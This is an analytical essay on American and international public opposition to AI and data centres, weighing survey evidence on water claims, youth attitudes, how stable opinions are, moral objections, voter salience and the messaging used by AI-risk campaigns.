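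Campaigners have made protest easier to copy. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, shared research and tactics with other towns over social media (Portland Press Herald). The activist group MediaJustice distributes a toolkit, *The People Say No* (2025), with fact sheets and a worksheet for planning messages. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups by the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier (Fortune, 2026).

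Campaign organisations separately counted 268 local Facebook groups with over 360,000 members, and estimated that membership had quadrupled between December 2025 and April 2026. The raw count rose almost fivefold, but OK Energy Today's *Growing data center opposition* (2026) explains that the organisations adjusted it because they had missed some groups in the earlier months. Joining a Facebook group takes one click, so membership is a poor guide to how many people would attend a council meeting.

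It is harder to establish whether one county's restriction causes another's. Miklian found that about one in 900 counties adopted a first restriction in any given month. In the three months after a neighbour with a shared opposition group had acted, the rate was five in 54. But five cases are very few, and neighbours often face the same developers and power company. After Miklian allowed for the state, the month and local projects, the estimated increase was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 12.7. Miklian describes a "snowball effect" but calls the test inconclusive.

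Copying a neighbour also isn't always a cascade, because a council may be waiting for evidence rather than ignoring it. Merrillville, Indiana, paused data centres for a year partly to see how a project next door turned out (Fortune (2026)).

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. The effect of formal restrictions is less clear. In counties that adopted one within six months of a project's announcement, 16% of projects had started construction, compared with 47% elsewhere. Most of the gap arose because the restricted projects were newer. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Developers had cancelled 24 projects in counties with early restrictions, but ten of those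 cancellations came before the restriction.

### Whether the water claim spread through a cascade

Many people have heard that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to answer one question. The claim began with a 2023 study by Shaolei Ren and colleagues, which estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used a half-litre bottle for every 10 to 50 answers. In September 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the newer GPT-4 used a bottle to write 100 words. Andy Masley's blog post *I might have found the specific way* traces the difference to an assumption that an answer from GPT-4 took 140 watt-hours of electricity, 35 times the figure for GPT-3. Dividing half a litre by 35 gives about 14 millilitres, which is within the 2023 study's range of 10 to 50 millilitres per answer.

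Current estimates are lower but vary widely. Google estimates that cooling its computers takes 0.26 millilitres of water for a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot, while the French company Mistral estimates 45 millilitres for a page-length answer, including indirect use. A half-litre bottle holds about 11 times Mistral's figure and over 1,900 times Google's. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which compares these estimates, attributes such differences to what each one includes and how it is calculated. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), two data centres can do identical work and use very different amounts of water, depending on their cooling systems and how nearby power stations generate electricity.

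Masley argues that worry about AI's water use is misplaced. He calculates that all American data centres, most of which served the ordinary internet, used about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in 2023 (quoted in Willison (2025)). He also found that Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* had overstated the water needs of a planned data centre in Chile by a factor of about 1,000, and Hao acknowledged the error (Wired (2025)).

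Data centres that use a small share of a country's water can still use a large share of the local supply. The largest can use about five million gallons a day, roughly as much as 17,000 households, according to figures in *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open AI models. Many are in places already short of water. The climate writer Ketan Joshi, in *How to breathe air when we’re drowning in big tech’s slop* (2026), says the industry's effects on water are "very real". Joshi blames bloggers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for starting the idea that these effects are fake, and OpenAI's Sam Altman for spreading it. (Masley heads an effective altruist organisation.) If Joshi is right, the dismissal of worries about water has also spread by repetition.

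In May 2023, only 10% of respondents to Verasight's survey *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* said they knew that an average conversation used about 16 ounces. By June 2026, "water" was among the most common words opponents of data centres used to explain their view, according to the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. Neither survey measured how many people believed the 16-ounce figure, and someone worried about their local water supply may never have heard it.

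The claim partly fits Kuran and Sunstein's description of an availability cascade, because it was vivid, easy to repeat and became more extreme as it spread. In their theory, repetition must also make a claim seem truer or safer to repeat, and nobody seems to have measured either effect for this claim. Doubters, including the head of OpenAI, have also continued to speak up. The evidence therefore supports the milder conclusion that an exaggerated number spread widely alongside a legitimate local concern.

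Correcting people's beliefs about water use might change few minds about data centres. Clark and Halsey told everyone in their survey that a Microsoft data centre had used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month. They also told a random third that seven golf courses use as much, which makes the amount sound modest, but this barely changed opposition. The Rainey Center, a think tank, claims that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts", but a pollster can choose facts that favour one side.

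### Whether dislike of AI is a fashion among the young

A fashion spreads because people want to look like others they admire, and it often fades once everyone has copied it. Thorbecke (2026) describes signs of such a fashion in *The Hottest Gen-Z Tech Trend?*, a Bloomberg column. Young women build decorated home-made computers called cyberdecks as a rejection of AI. One maker's videos have had tens of millions of views, and one refurbisher's iPod sales rose almost 50% in a year.

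Thorbecke argues that this is more than fashion, because young people are reacting to companies that put AI into products without asking them. The technology analyst Sara Watson makes a similar point about consent in the Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)*, and also connects the trend with people being tired of screens and advertising. This suggests another problem with the sales figures, because someone can buy an iPod to avoid adverts and have no opinion about AI.

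Surveys are better evidence because people answer them in private and gain no status from their answers. In October 2026, 65% of Americans under 30 told ABC News that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Pew's figures also show that concern among young adults has grown over several years, which is slower than a fashion usually spreads.

But young people haven't been consistently hostile to AI. In December 2025, younger respondents to Clark and Halsey's survey viewed it more favourably than older ones did. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that people aged 18 to 34 were more optimistic about AI's future development than any other age group, with 47% optimistic and 36% pessimistic. In Annenberg's survey that summer, 70% of people under 30 opposed a local data centre, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. The pollsters and questions differ, so this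 may not be a real reversal. If it is, a change that fast could reflect either fashion or a bad spring for graduates looking for work. Asking the same young people about AI and their job searches every few months could show which, because fashion should affect those with secure jobs as much as everyone else.

### Why AI is more popular in China

In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, while in China 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who quotes these figures in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, blames American distrust partly on AI companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products. Chatbots can do much the same things in both countries, so the technology alone can't explain the gap.

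The difference between Chinese and American opinion could come from social context, since Chinese news media and officials may present AI more favourably and Americans may hear more warnings. It could also come from different interests. People whose incomes have usually risen with new technology have reason to expect the same from AI, whereas someone who thinks that only the rich gain from economic growth has reason to expect little. The two populations could then disagree without either having copied its opinion. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, in which case the survey overstates AI's popularity there.

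Comparing national averages can't separate these explanations, but comparing people with similar jobs, incomes and expectations in the two countries would help. If the gap nearly disappeared, interests would account for most of it. If Chinese and American accountants with the same prospects still disagreed sharply, social context would be the better explanation.

Appeals to the national interest may do little by themselves. In a survey experiment in Germany, reported in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, reminding people of the case for national control over digital technology only slightly increased support for data centres.

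### Whether several grievances make opposition firmer

Opposition to AI can be durable even if it combines many other grievances. Sharmin Hossain, a protester in Philadelphia, told the broadcaster WHYY that she objected to data centres because of climate change, water use, electricity costs and surveillance (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*). A developer who installed a better cooling system would address only one of her four objections.

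Having several grievances makes a person's opposition to AI much firmer only if the grievances are largely independent. Suppose someone has four grievances and will stop opposing AI only when all four are gone. If each has a 30% chance of going away within five years, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But if all four depend on a single belief, such as that the economy is rigged, they could disappear together, and the chance would be 30%.

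The same applies to the public as a whole. In Gallup's surveys, 71% of Americans opposed a local data centre, and 18% of those opponents mentioned water. If everyone who mentioned water changed sides, 58% of Americans would still be opposed.

The most useful test is to remove one grievance and check whether the people who relied on it become less opposed to AI. They should if the grievance was causing their opposition. If it stood in for something else, they should find another reason and remain as opposed. Opposition that depends on the wider mood should fall when living costs ease or a different party takes power, even if AI and data centres haven't changed.

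Offers of money come close to such a test, because they should satisfy people who mainly object to the cost. In October 2026, a majority of the 2,500 voters surveyed for Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) said that no one-off payment would persuade them to accept a data centre nearby. When a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, some compared it to a bribe. In the University of Virginia's June survey, by contrast, the median price at which people would change their minds was $10,000. The payment in that survey was a tax rebate agreed as part of a deal with the local government, which may have seemed more respectable than cash.

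In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 57% of likely voters would keep out a data centre with no rules on AI, but only 38% would keep out one with safety rules. Such rules do nothing about noise, water or bills, so the 19-point fall suggests that some people's real objection is to AI. Some of the fall may be due to the wording, because "no AI-specific rules" sounds alarming to someone who hadn't thought about rules before.

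A stronger experiment would divide people into groups at random, offer each group a different binding promise, such as using recycled water, freezing electricity bills or holding a public vote, and then ask those who still objected why. Developers could run a version in real towns, where residents would have time to hear from opponents and decide whether they believed the promise.

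## Whether opposition to AI holds up when tested

Most Americans seem to keep roughly the same opinion of AI for at least a few months, but very few choose a candidate because of that opinion. There is much weaker evidence on whether opponents would keep their opinion after hearing the best case for AI. That is a better test of whether their view is considered.

### Whether the same people keep their opinion

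The most useful evidence on stability comes from two surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran about four months apart in 2026, because 1,241 people answered both. Annenberg compared each person's two answers on how AI would affect the country.

The correlation between those answers was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means the spring answers didn't help predict the summer ones and 1 means they predicted them perfectly. Annenberg published the correlation but not the number of people who switched. We can estimate that number by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of the people who were negative in spring would have been negative again in summer. Nearly all the others would have moved to the middle answer, and about 4% of the spring opponents would have become positive.

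Much of this movement may be noise. Juranek and Pochwatko's Polish questionnaire implied a reliability of about 0.57 for a single statement about AI. If Annenberg's question is about as reliable, the two sets of answers would correlate at about 0.57 even if nobody's opinion had changed. The actual correlation is slightly higher, which leaves little room for real changes of mind. The comparison is rough, because the questions and the countries differ. But people's opinions of AI were also about as steady as their reports of how often they used it, which correlated at 0.66.

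The 0.64 figure probably overstates slightly how settled the public's opinions are. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because Annenberg left out anyone who had answered "not sure", and those people are the least likely to have a firm opinion. Four months is also short enough that a second-hand opinion would easily last if the people it came from hadn't changed their minds.

Opinion of data centres was less steady, with a correlation of 0.55. Among the same 1,241 people, the share opposed to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points (95% interval 9.0 to 16.1). If everyone had moved by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed high, so some people must have moved much further than others. In the full samples, opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats, 15 among Republicans and at least 8 in every age group. Party leaders rarely persuade both sides of the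 same thing at once, so party cues are an unlikely explanation. News stories, local campaigns or people's own electricity bills could have caused the rise.

A settled opinion should also survive a change of wording, and general opinion of AI does less well here. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society in early 2026, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The answers to the first question add up to only 57%, so it probably had a middle option that the second lacked. Some people may also expect the technology to develop well and society to suffer from it. Either way, a campaigner or a company could cite whichever result suited them.

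Surveying the same people repeatedly can't show whether opposition to AI lasts if the firmest opponents are missing. The Knowledge Media Research Center in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed Americans six times about how they used and saw AI, recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid surveys. According to *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the final round, the researchers turned away anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it soon. The surveys can therefore track how users' opinions develop, but not the opinions of people who reject AI.

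### Whether news coverage changes opinions

If most opposition came from journalists, people who read more negative coverage of AI should have become more negative about it. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues tested this in the Netherlands in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They surveyed the same adults several times and asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news websites, and used a language model to rate whether each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT was positive, neutral or negative.

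The researchers then estimated what each person had read in the four weeks before each survey:

exposure = the sum, over all outlets, of days per week the person used the outlet × number of articles × average tone.

Tone ranged from −1, if every sentence about ChatGPT was negative, to +1, if every one was positive. Suppose someone read a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week. If the newspaper had run 10 articles with an average tone of −0.2 and the site had run 20 with an average tone of +0.1, the person's exposure would be (5 × 10 × −0.2) + (2 × 20 × 0.1) = −6.

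News coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't heard of it by the previous survey, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would learn of it, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no significant effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Opinions became slightly more positive over the year.

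This counts against the simplest version of the second-hand account, in which readers copy their newspaper's attitude, but it is weaker evidence against other versions. The overall tone of the coverage hardly changed during the study, so readers had little to react to, and about half of the original 2,216 participants had left by the fifth survey. Dubèl and colleagues measured how often people watched television news and used YouTube, TikTok and Twitter, but not what they saw there, and they didn't study conversations with friends. Lazarsfeld's two-step flow, in which people hear of a new technology from the news and decide what to think of it partly by talking to others, would predict something like this result.

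### Whether opponents would accept AI if it worked

Some opponents may object to AI however much good it does. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6% to 44%. Most of these opponents gave answers that suggest a moral conviction. They said they would object whatever the consequences, and that the use was wrong everywhere and in any amount.

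"Most" only means more than half, so absolute opponents could make up anywhere from 22% to 44% of the public for the least popular use, and from 3% to 6% for the most popular. Most outright opponents could therefore be immovable even though most Americans were not. The survey by Scott and colleagues found more absolute opposition to genetically modified food, at about 45% of the public.

The type of AI also makes a difference. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered AI art, companionship, legal tools and chatbots. Most opponents of the first three disregarded possible risks and benefits, so chatbots appear to be the exception. Far more people have used a chatbot than have faced an AI tool in court, and experience may encourage them to judge chatbots by how well they work. Or chatbots may offend fewer moral beliefs than AI romantic partners do.

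The researchers think that people react morally first and find reasons afterwards. People who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose the others, and a single underlying attitude explained the pattern of answers better than separate judgements about each use. People with moral objections usually explained them in practical terms. On this view, someone who objects to AI's water use, and then to its errors once the water figures turn out to be small, is looking for reasons to support a feeling.

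But the surveys can't show which came first. Someone who distrusts AI companies, or has concluded that AI makes too many mistakes, would also oppose several uses of it, and the practical reasons they gave would be their real ones. Royzman and colleagues' objection about genetically modified food also applies, since opponents who are asked about harmless AI may answer with the real technology in mind.

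It is also easy to tell a researcher that no benefit would change your mind. To test whether people acted on their answers, the team invited some of them back 75 and 573 days later to do a task in which AI could help them. Each standard deviation of stronger moral opposition was associated with 42% less AI use. If a person with average scores used AI ten times, someone one standard deviation higher would use it about six times, and someone two standard deviations higher between three and four times.

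The early answers predicted behaviour 573 days later, which is some of the best evidence that opposition to AI can last. It doesn't show that people avoided AI for moral reasons, because those who think AI is unreliable would also avoid it, even in a task where it would have helped. The people who came back may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

The registered trial *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* tests whether people will give up money to act on their opposition to AI. Each participant can leave a $100 donation unchanged or change it to any amount between nothing and $200. Participants earn a bonus of 75 cents if they leave it unchanged and 50 cents or nothing if they change it, so acting on opposition to AI costs them at least 25 cents. That is a small amount, but it makes the choice more informative than an answer that costs nothing. Larger bonuses would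 show how many people keep their position as the cost rises.

A moral conviction also doesn't show where someone's opinion came from. The same team analysed nearly 70,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. The sharpest increase in moral language about AI came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Some Americans may therefore have learned from journalists to see AI as a moral issue, but journalists may equally have been reporting what people already felt.

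A person can also reach a moral conviction by thinking carefully. In an essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that it could be reasonable to object to AI regardless of its consequences, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to see things as moral issues. Suppose a woman believes that only a human should sentence someone to prison. Evidence that an AI judge makes fewer mistakes won't change her mind, because her objection isn't about mistakes. A better test of whether she has weighed her view would be to ask what she would say to a prisoner whom a human judge had wrongly convicted.

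### How people respond to argument and discussion

Deliberative polls are designed to measure what people think after weighing an issue. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts from different sides and discuss the subject in small groups, then survey them again. If opposition to AI is mostly a considered view, few opponents should change their minds. A large shift would suggest that many had not considered the arguments on the other side.

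An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had some of these features, but it did not use a random sample or give both sides equal time. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

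Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. If each of the 35 changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of at least 29 rises would have been less than one in 10,000. So the event almost certainly changed people's views, or at least what they were willing to tell a pollster.

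| How much people had heard of the argument | Number | Gave a higher risk | Gave a lower risk | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard less of the argument changed their estimates more, as Zaller's theory predicts, because a new consideration counts for more when someone has few others to weigh against it. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the rest. Only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to interpret.

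Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and rose most among people who had heard little of the argument before. After about an hour's discussion, these newcomers were more worried than before and surer of their view, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has thought about AI for long.

The audience was unusually worried about AI. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Their average risk estimate was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. Some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares surveyed people straight after the event, so the change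 may have faded within weeks.

The event is also a poor test of whether opposition to AI is a considered view, because Soares argued that AI is more dangerous than most people think, and enthusiasts are the people most likely to resist that argument. Opponents would need to hear an equally able speaker explain how AI could cure diseases or make services cheaper, and then answer the same questions again a few months later. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built to argue about basic income could do this for thousands of people at little cost.

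### How much AI matters to voters

Americans often dislike something without letting it decide their vote. The political scientist Andy Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) that they are anxious about AI but have not yet begun a backlash, which he defines as negative feeling together with concrete demands for punitive policies. He wrote in the essay that AI wasn't among Americans' 20 most important issues. In a shorter post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?*, he put it 29th, its rank among 39 issues in a January survey by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research.

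Press reports of the same research gave the opposite impression because they mostly described which issues AI had overtaken. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had become a bigger issue for voters than guns, climate change, child care, gas prices or abortion. That can be true even if AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, as Hall reports, since ten issues would still rank below it. Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue.

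Neither description shows how many people would base their vote on AI. Suppose a tenth of voters will support only candidates who share their view of abortion and everyone else hardly cares about the issue, while every voter thinks AI is moderately important. AI would rank above abortion on average but decide fewer votes. Rankings can also change quickly. Gas prices ranked below AI in January, but by November most voters were concerned about them, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

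Hall also cites a Fox News poll from April 2026 that let people name the most important issue in their own words. AI had no category of its own, and only 1% of answers were classed as "other", so at most 1% could have named it. This is good evidence that AI was hardly anyone's top issue. But the pollster may have filed an answer such as "losing my job to AI" under the economy, and the question didn't measure how many people had AI as a lesser concern.

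The November midterm elections mostly supported Hall's view. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving around three in ten for all other issues. In an AP-NORC survey shortly before the vote, living costs also ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

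The day after the election, however, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. The difference from Cygnal's 1% is too large to be chance, and probably arose because the pollsters asked different kinds of question. People who can name only one reason for their vote will name AI only if it mattered more to them than the economy. When they rate issues one at a time, they can call ten of them important, and few will tell a pollster that a subject in the news doesn't matter. A change of wording had a similar effect within the poll that OpenAI paid for, raising the share who said data centres had influenced them from 33% to 57%. Some voters also care about a data centre nearby without thinking of it as an AI issue.

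Even 1% of voters could matter in a close race. If they all switched from one main candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would move by two points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The real effect was probably smaller, because many of those voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway, and some may have favoured AI.

Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). Their victories don't prove that the issue helped them, because they also campaigned on other subjects in a year when most voters were worried about prices. Comparing them with similar Democrats who said little about data centres would be more informative.

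Votes on data centres themselves had a much clearer result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opponents of development won nearly all the local ballot measures, and that large majorities of voters nationwide opposed having a data centre in their community. Salience is not a problem in a ballot measure, because people can vote against a data centre directly even if the issue would never decide their vote for governor.

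Cygnal's poll contains a similar contrast. Buchanan reported that when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This suggests that many voters would welcome strict rules from a politician they had chosen for other reasons. But politicians are also free to do nothing, since few voters would punish them for it.

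### Whether people who dislike AI still use it

Many Americans who expect AI to harm the country use it themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 that 79% of adults had used or interacted with AI in the past month. We can work out how much of the opposition comes from users by combining the sizes of the user and non-user groups with each group's opinions.

| Use of AI in the past month | Share of adults | Expect AI to harm the country | Share of everyone who expects harm |
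|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 54% | 29% |
| Light | 45% | 40% | 46% |
| Heavy | 34% | 29% | 25% |

About seven in ten of the people who expected harm had therefore used AI in the past month, and a quarter were heavy users. The same method puts past-month use at nearly eight in ten among opponents of local data centres, so most opposition comes from people who have tried AI.

People can use AI and sincerely object to it, as many do with social media, though critics sometimes take their use as a sign that they don't mean what they say. An employee may use a chatbot because her manager expects it. People also come across AI in search engines and customer service without choosing it, and Annenberg's question counted "interacting" with it.

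AI use may also have stopped rising for some Americans. Between spring and summer, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The largest rise was among people aged 65 and over, from 25% to 34%, so students using AI less during school holidays probably doesn't explain the whole change. One summer's figures don't establish a trend, and people may differ in what they count as AI.

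Over the same months, the share expecting harm rose from 46% to 54% among non-users, but fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. This could happen without anyone changing their opinion, if people who disliked AI stopped using it and so moved from the user groups to the non-users. Annenberg interviewed nearly all of the same people twice, so it could check who had stopped. Each group is also small enough for chance to account for much of the change.

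If people gave up AI because they disliked it, that would be good evidence that their dislike was sincere. It would also fit Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' finding that people with stronger moral objections used AI less in a later task. But not using AI may also cause dislike, because non-users miss its benefits and hear mostly about its harms. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving a random half of non-users free access and training for a few months, then asking both halves what they thought of AI.

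### Whether job losses would start a backlash

Hall predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public widely blames AI. He calls the figure arbitrary, but it has some basis in recent estimates, which suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point rise could therefore reduce the party's vote by two points, and Hall notes that a loss of that size would have defeated Donald Trump in 2024.

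The estimates may not apply to AI, because they come from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank, whereas AI could put people out of work while the economy grew. Voters might then be angrier than in an ordinary recession, because they could see other people getting rich. Job losses could also affect far more people than those who lose their jobs. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. Someone with a secure job may react when a neighbour is laid off or a daughter can't find her first job.

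In May, Hall saw little sign in the employment figures that AI was destroying jobs. Recent graduates had become more likely to be unemployed than workers in general, but that change happened in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He also cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. That one-point difference is half what his prediction requires, so the backlash he describes may never come if the economists are right.

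However, people are already worried about their own work. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Since 30% of adults weren't working, that is about four in ten workers. This worry could lead people to demand action from politicians before unemployment rises, especially if a few well-known companies announced large job cuts and blamed AI.

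Hall also argues, in a post that Marginal Revolution quoted, that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without "meaningful political action". That is a useful warning against treating unfavorable polls as a political movement, but it leaves out California's privacy law and the federal law on TikTok. Dislike of a technology can produce laws without a general backlash, particularly when it coincides with another concern such as national security.

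Events since May have also weakened part of Hall's case. He wrote then that politicians weren't yet pushing a radical agenda on AI, and that most state bills on AI and work dealt with narrow matters such as monitoring employees. By November, hundreds of local governments had restricted data centres, and voters had approved nearly every local measure against them. These concrete demands for restrictive policies came without a rise in unemployment of the size he had in mind. Hall could reply that residents were protecting their neighbourhoods rather than punishing AI companies, and he noted in May that the writer Matthew Yglesias had made a similar argument about data centres.

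A rise in unemployment would be a good test of where opinions come from only if researchers could separate the effect of job losses from the effect of what people heard about them. If opposition grew most among people who had lost work to AI, or had seen friends lose it, they would be responding to experience. If it grew just as much in towns and occupations that AI had barely touched, what people heard would probably have mattered more. Journalists, politicians and creators would play a part either way, because Hall's condition requires the public to blame AI, and workers who lose a job often can't tell whether AI, a recession or a bad manager was responsible.

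### Results of the five tests

| Test | Result | How sure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence in the same people | Opinions of AI in general were fairly steady over four months; opposition to local data centres rose quickly | Fairly sure for a few months, unsure for years |
| Moral conviction | Most outright opponents would object whatever the benefits, but they are a minority of the public | Moderately sure that they report this, less sure that they would stick to it |
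| Argument and discussion | An hour's event raised estimates of AI risk, mostly among people new to the argument | Weak evidence: 89 volunteers, and no test of the case for AI |
| Salience | AI decided few votes for candidates, but opponents of data centres won nearly every local measure | Very sure of the local results, fairly sure about candidates |
| Behaviour | Most people who expect AI to do harm also use it, and stronger moral objections go with less use | Fairly sure of both patterns, unsure of their causes |

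## What this means for campaigns about AI risk

Some campaigners worry less about jobs or data centres than about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take power away from people. Public anger about AI could help them win safety rules, but there is an argument against relying on it.

1. Much of the opposition to AI is second-hand.
2. Second-hand opinions change when trusted communicators change sides or another issue takes over.
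3. Most opponents are not moved by the risks these campaigners care about.
4. So campaigners should not count current anger as lasting support.

The argument for caution is that the public's anger may not last and may not be about extinction. People who borrowed their opinion from a politician may drop it, and people with a settled hatred of data centres may never care about extinction. Either problem alone would be a reason for caution, so a critic has to answer both.

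### Whether the opposition is second-hand

The best evidence that people borrow their opposition is that Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on AI after Donald Trump returned to office. But the parties' supporters still agree about many specific safeguards, and some of that agreement persists when people hear counter-arguments. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, asked whether companies should have to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions about people. Respondents judged arguments for and against this rule. A majority found it convincing that the rule would be government over-reach, yet 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported the rule.

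Many voters also favour strict rules when a pollster mentions a drawback. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Trump has cited that risk to argue against regulation. But the majority could be mostly Democrats, so the poll doesn't show that Trump's supporters resisted his argument.

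*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing European rules were adequate, and concluded that people don't simply follow party cues. The finding is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because thinking the current rules are too weak is almost the same as wanting stronger ones, and people can adopt either opinion from others.

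The premise therefore seems to describe the gap between the parties better than it describes the wish for basic safeguards. A person can like AI and still want companies to test it. A campaign for a specific safeguard may have firmer support than one that relies on everyone who tells pollsters that AI is bad.

### Whether borrowed opinions would change

Borrowed opinions can change quickly, as they did when Danish parties reversed their positions on benefits, but they can also persist. Opposition to genetically modified food has lasted for decades. People who hear the same view from friends, colleagues and several creators may hardly notice when one politician abandons it.

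Opposition to AI need not collapse even if many opponents hold their opinion second-hand. Suppose 50% of adults oppose AI and 40% of them hold that opinion second-hand. If a quarter of this second-hand group follow someone they trust to the other side, opposition falls by 50 × 0.4 × 0.25, or five percentage points. A much larger fall would require many communicators to change sides at about the same time, which is most likely when a party leader changes position.

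Public attention to AI could fade more easily than opposition to it. AI was already a low priority for most voters, and a recession or a war could push it out of the news without changing anyone's mind about it.

The premise also does not determine whether opposition to AI will grow or shrink. If a conservative broadcaster came to fear AI, many listeners might do the same. Campaigners therefore have reason to treat current support as uncertain, but not to assume it will shrink.

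### Whether opponents care about existential risk

People who want to rouse the public against AI risks have found that warning of extinction works poorly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four random messages and asked for the most and least compelling, so a person saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

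Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. They recommend campaigning on harms people can already picture, hoping this will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

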